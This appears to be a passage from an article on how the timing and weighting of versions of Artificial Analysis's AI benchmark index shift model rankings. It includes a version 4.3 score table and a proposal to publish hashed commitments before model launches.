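Artificial Analysis does not update its index on a fixed schedule. It delayed version 4.2 for stability, then rushed its release because progress was fast. Both reasons are good, but they support opposite choices about timing, and the company decides which applies.

Frequent launches also make it difficult to wait for a quiet period. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 in just over a week. The top three models came from three developers and were within three points of each other. Almost any date for a new version of the index would have fallen just before or just after a launch.

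September gives a rough measure of what is at stake. Between 3 and 7 September, the changes of version improved Astra's position by 5 points relative to Claude Fable 5.1 and by 6 relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, the top six models were all within 6 points of each other, as the results from Artificial Analysis show:

| Model | Score on version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
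| Claude Opus 5 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 |

A shift as large as Astra's would have brought the sixth-ranked model level with the first. If version 4.2 had come out two days earlier, the news on Astra's launch day would have been that it ranked second in the world and was clearly better than its predecessor.

The later ranking may well be the fairer one. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a real strength that the older version could not measure. There is also no evidence that Artificial Analysis chose the date or the weights to help OpenAI. Its co-founder George Cameron told 장 that scores and ranks naturally change as the index keeps up with what AI can do. But a maintainer usually knows how the leading models perform on a new test before deciding when to add it and how much weight to give it. Outsiders cannot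 check whether this knowledge influenced those decisions.

The hashes that Morla and colleagues used for private questions could provide such a check. Before a model's launch, Artificial Analysis could publish a hash of a file containing the next version's tests, weights and release date. Developers couldn't use the hash for training. When the version came out, the company would publish the file, and anyone could confirm that the company had settled the rules before seeing the new model's scores.
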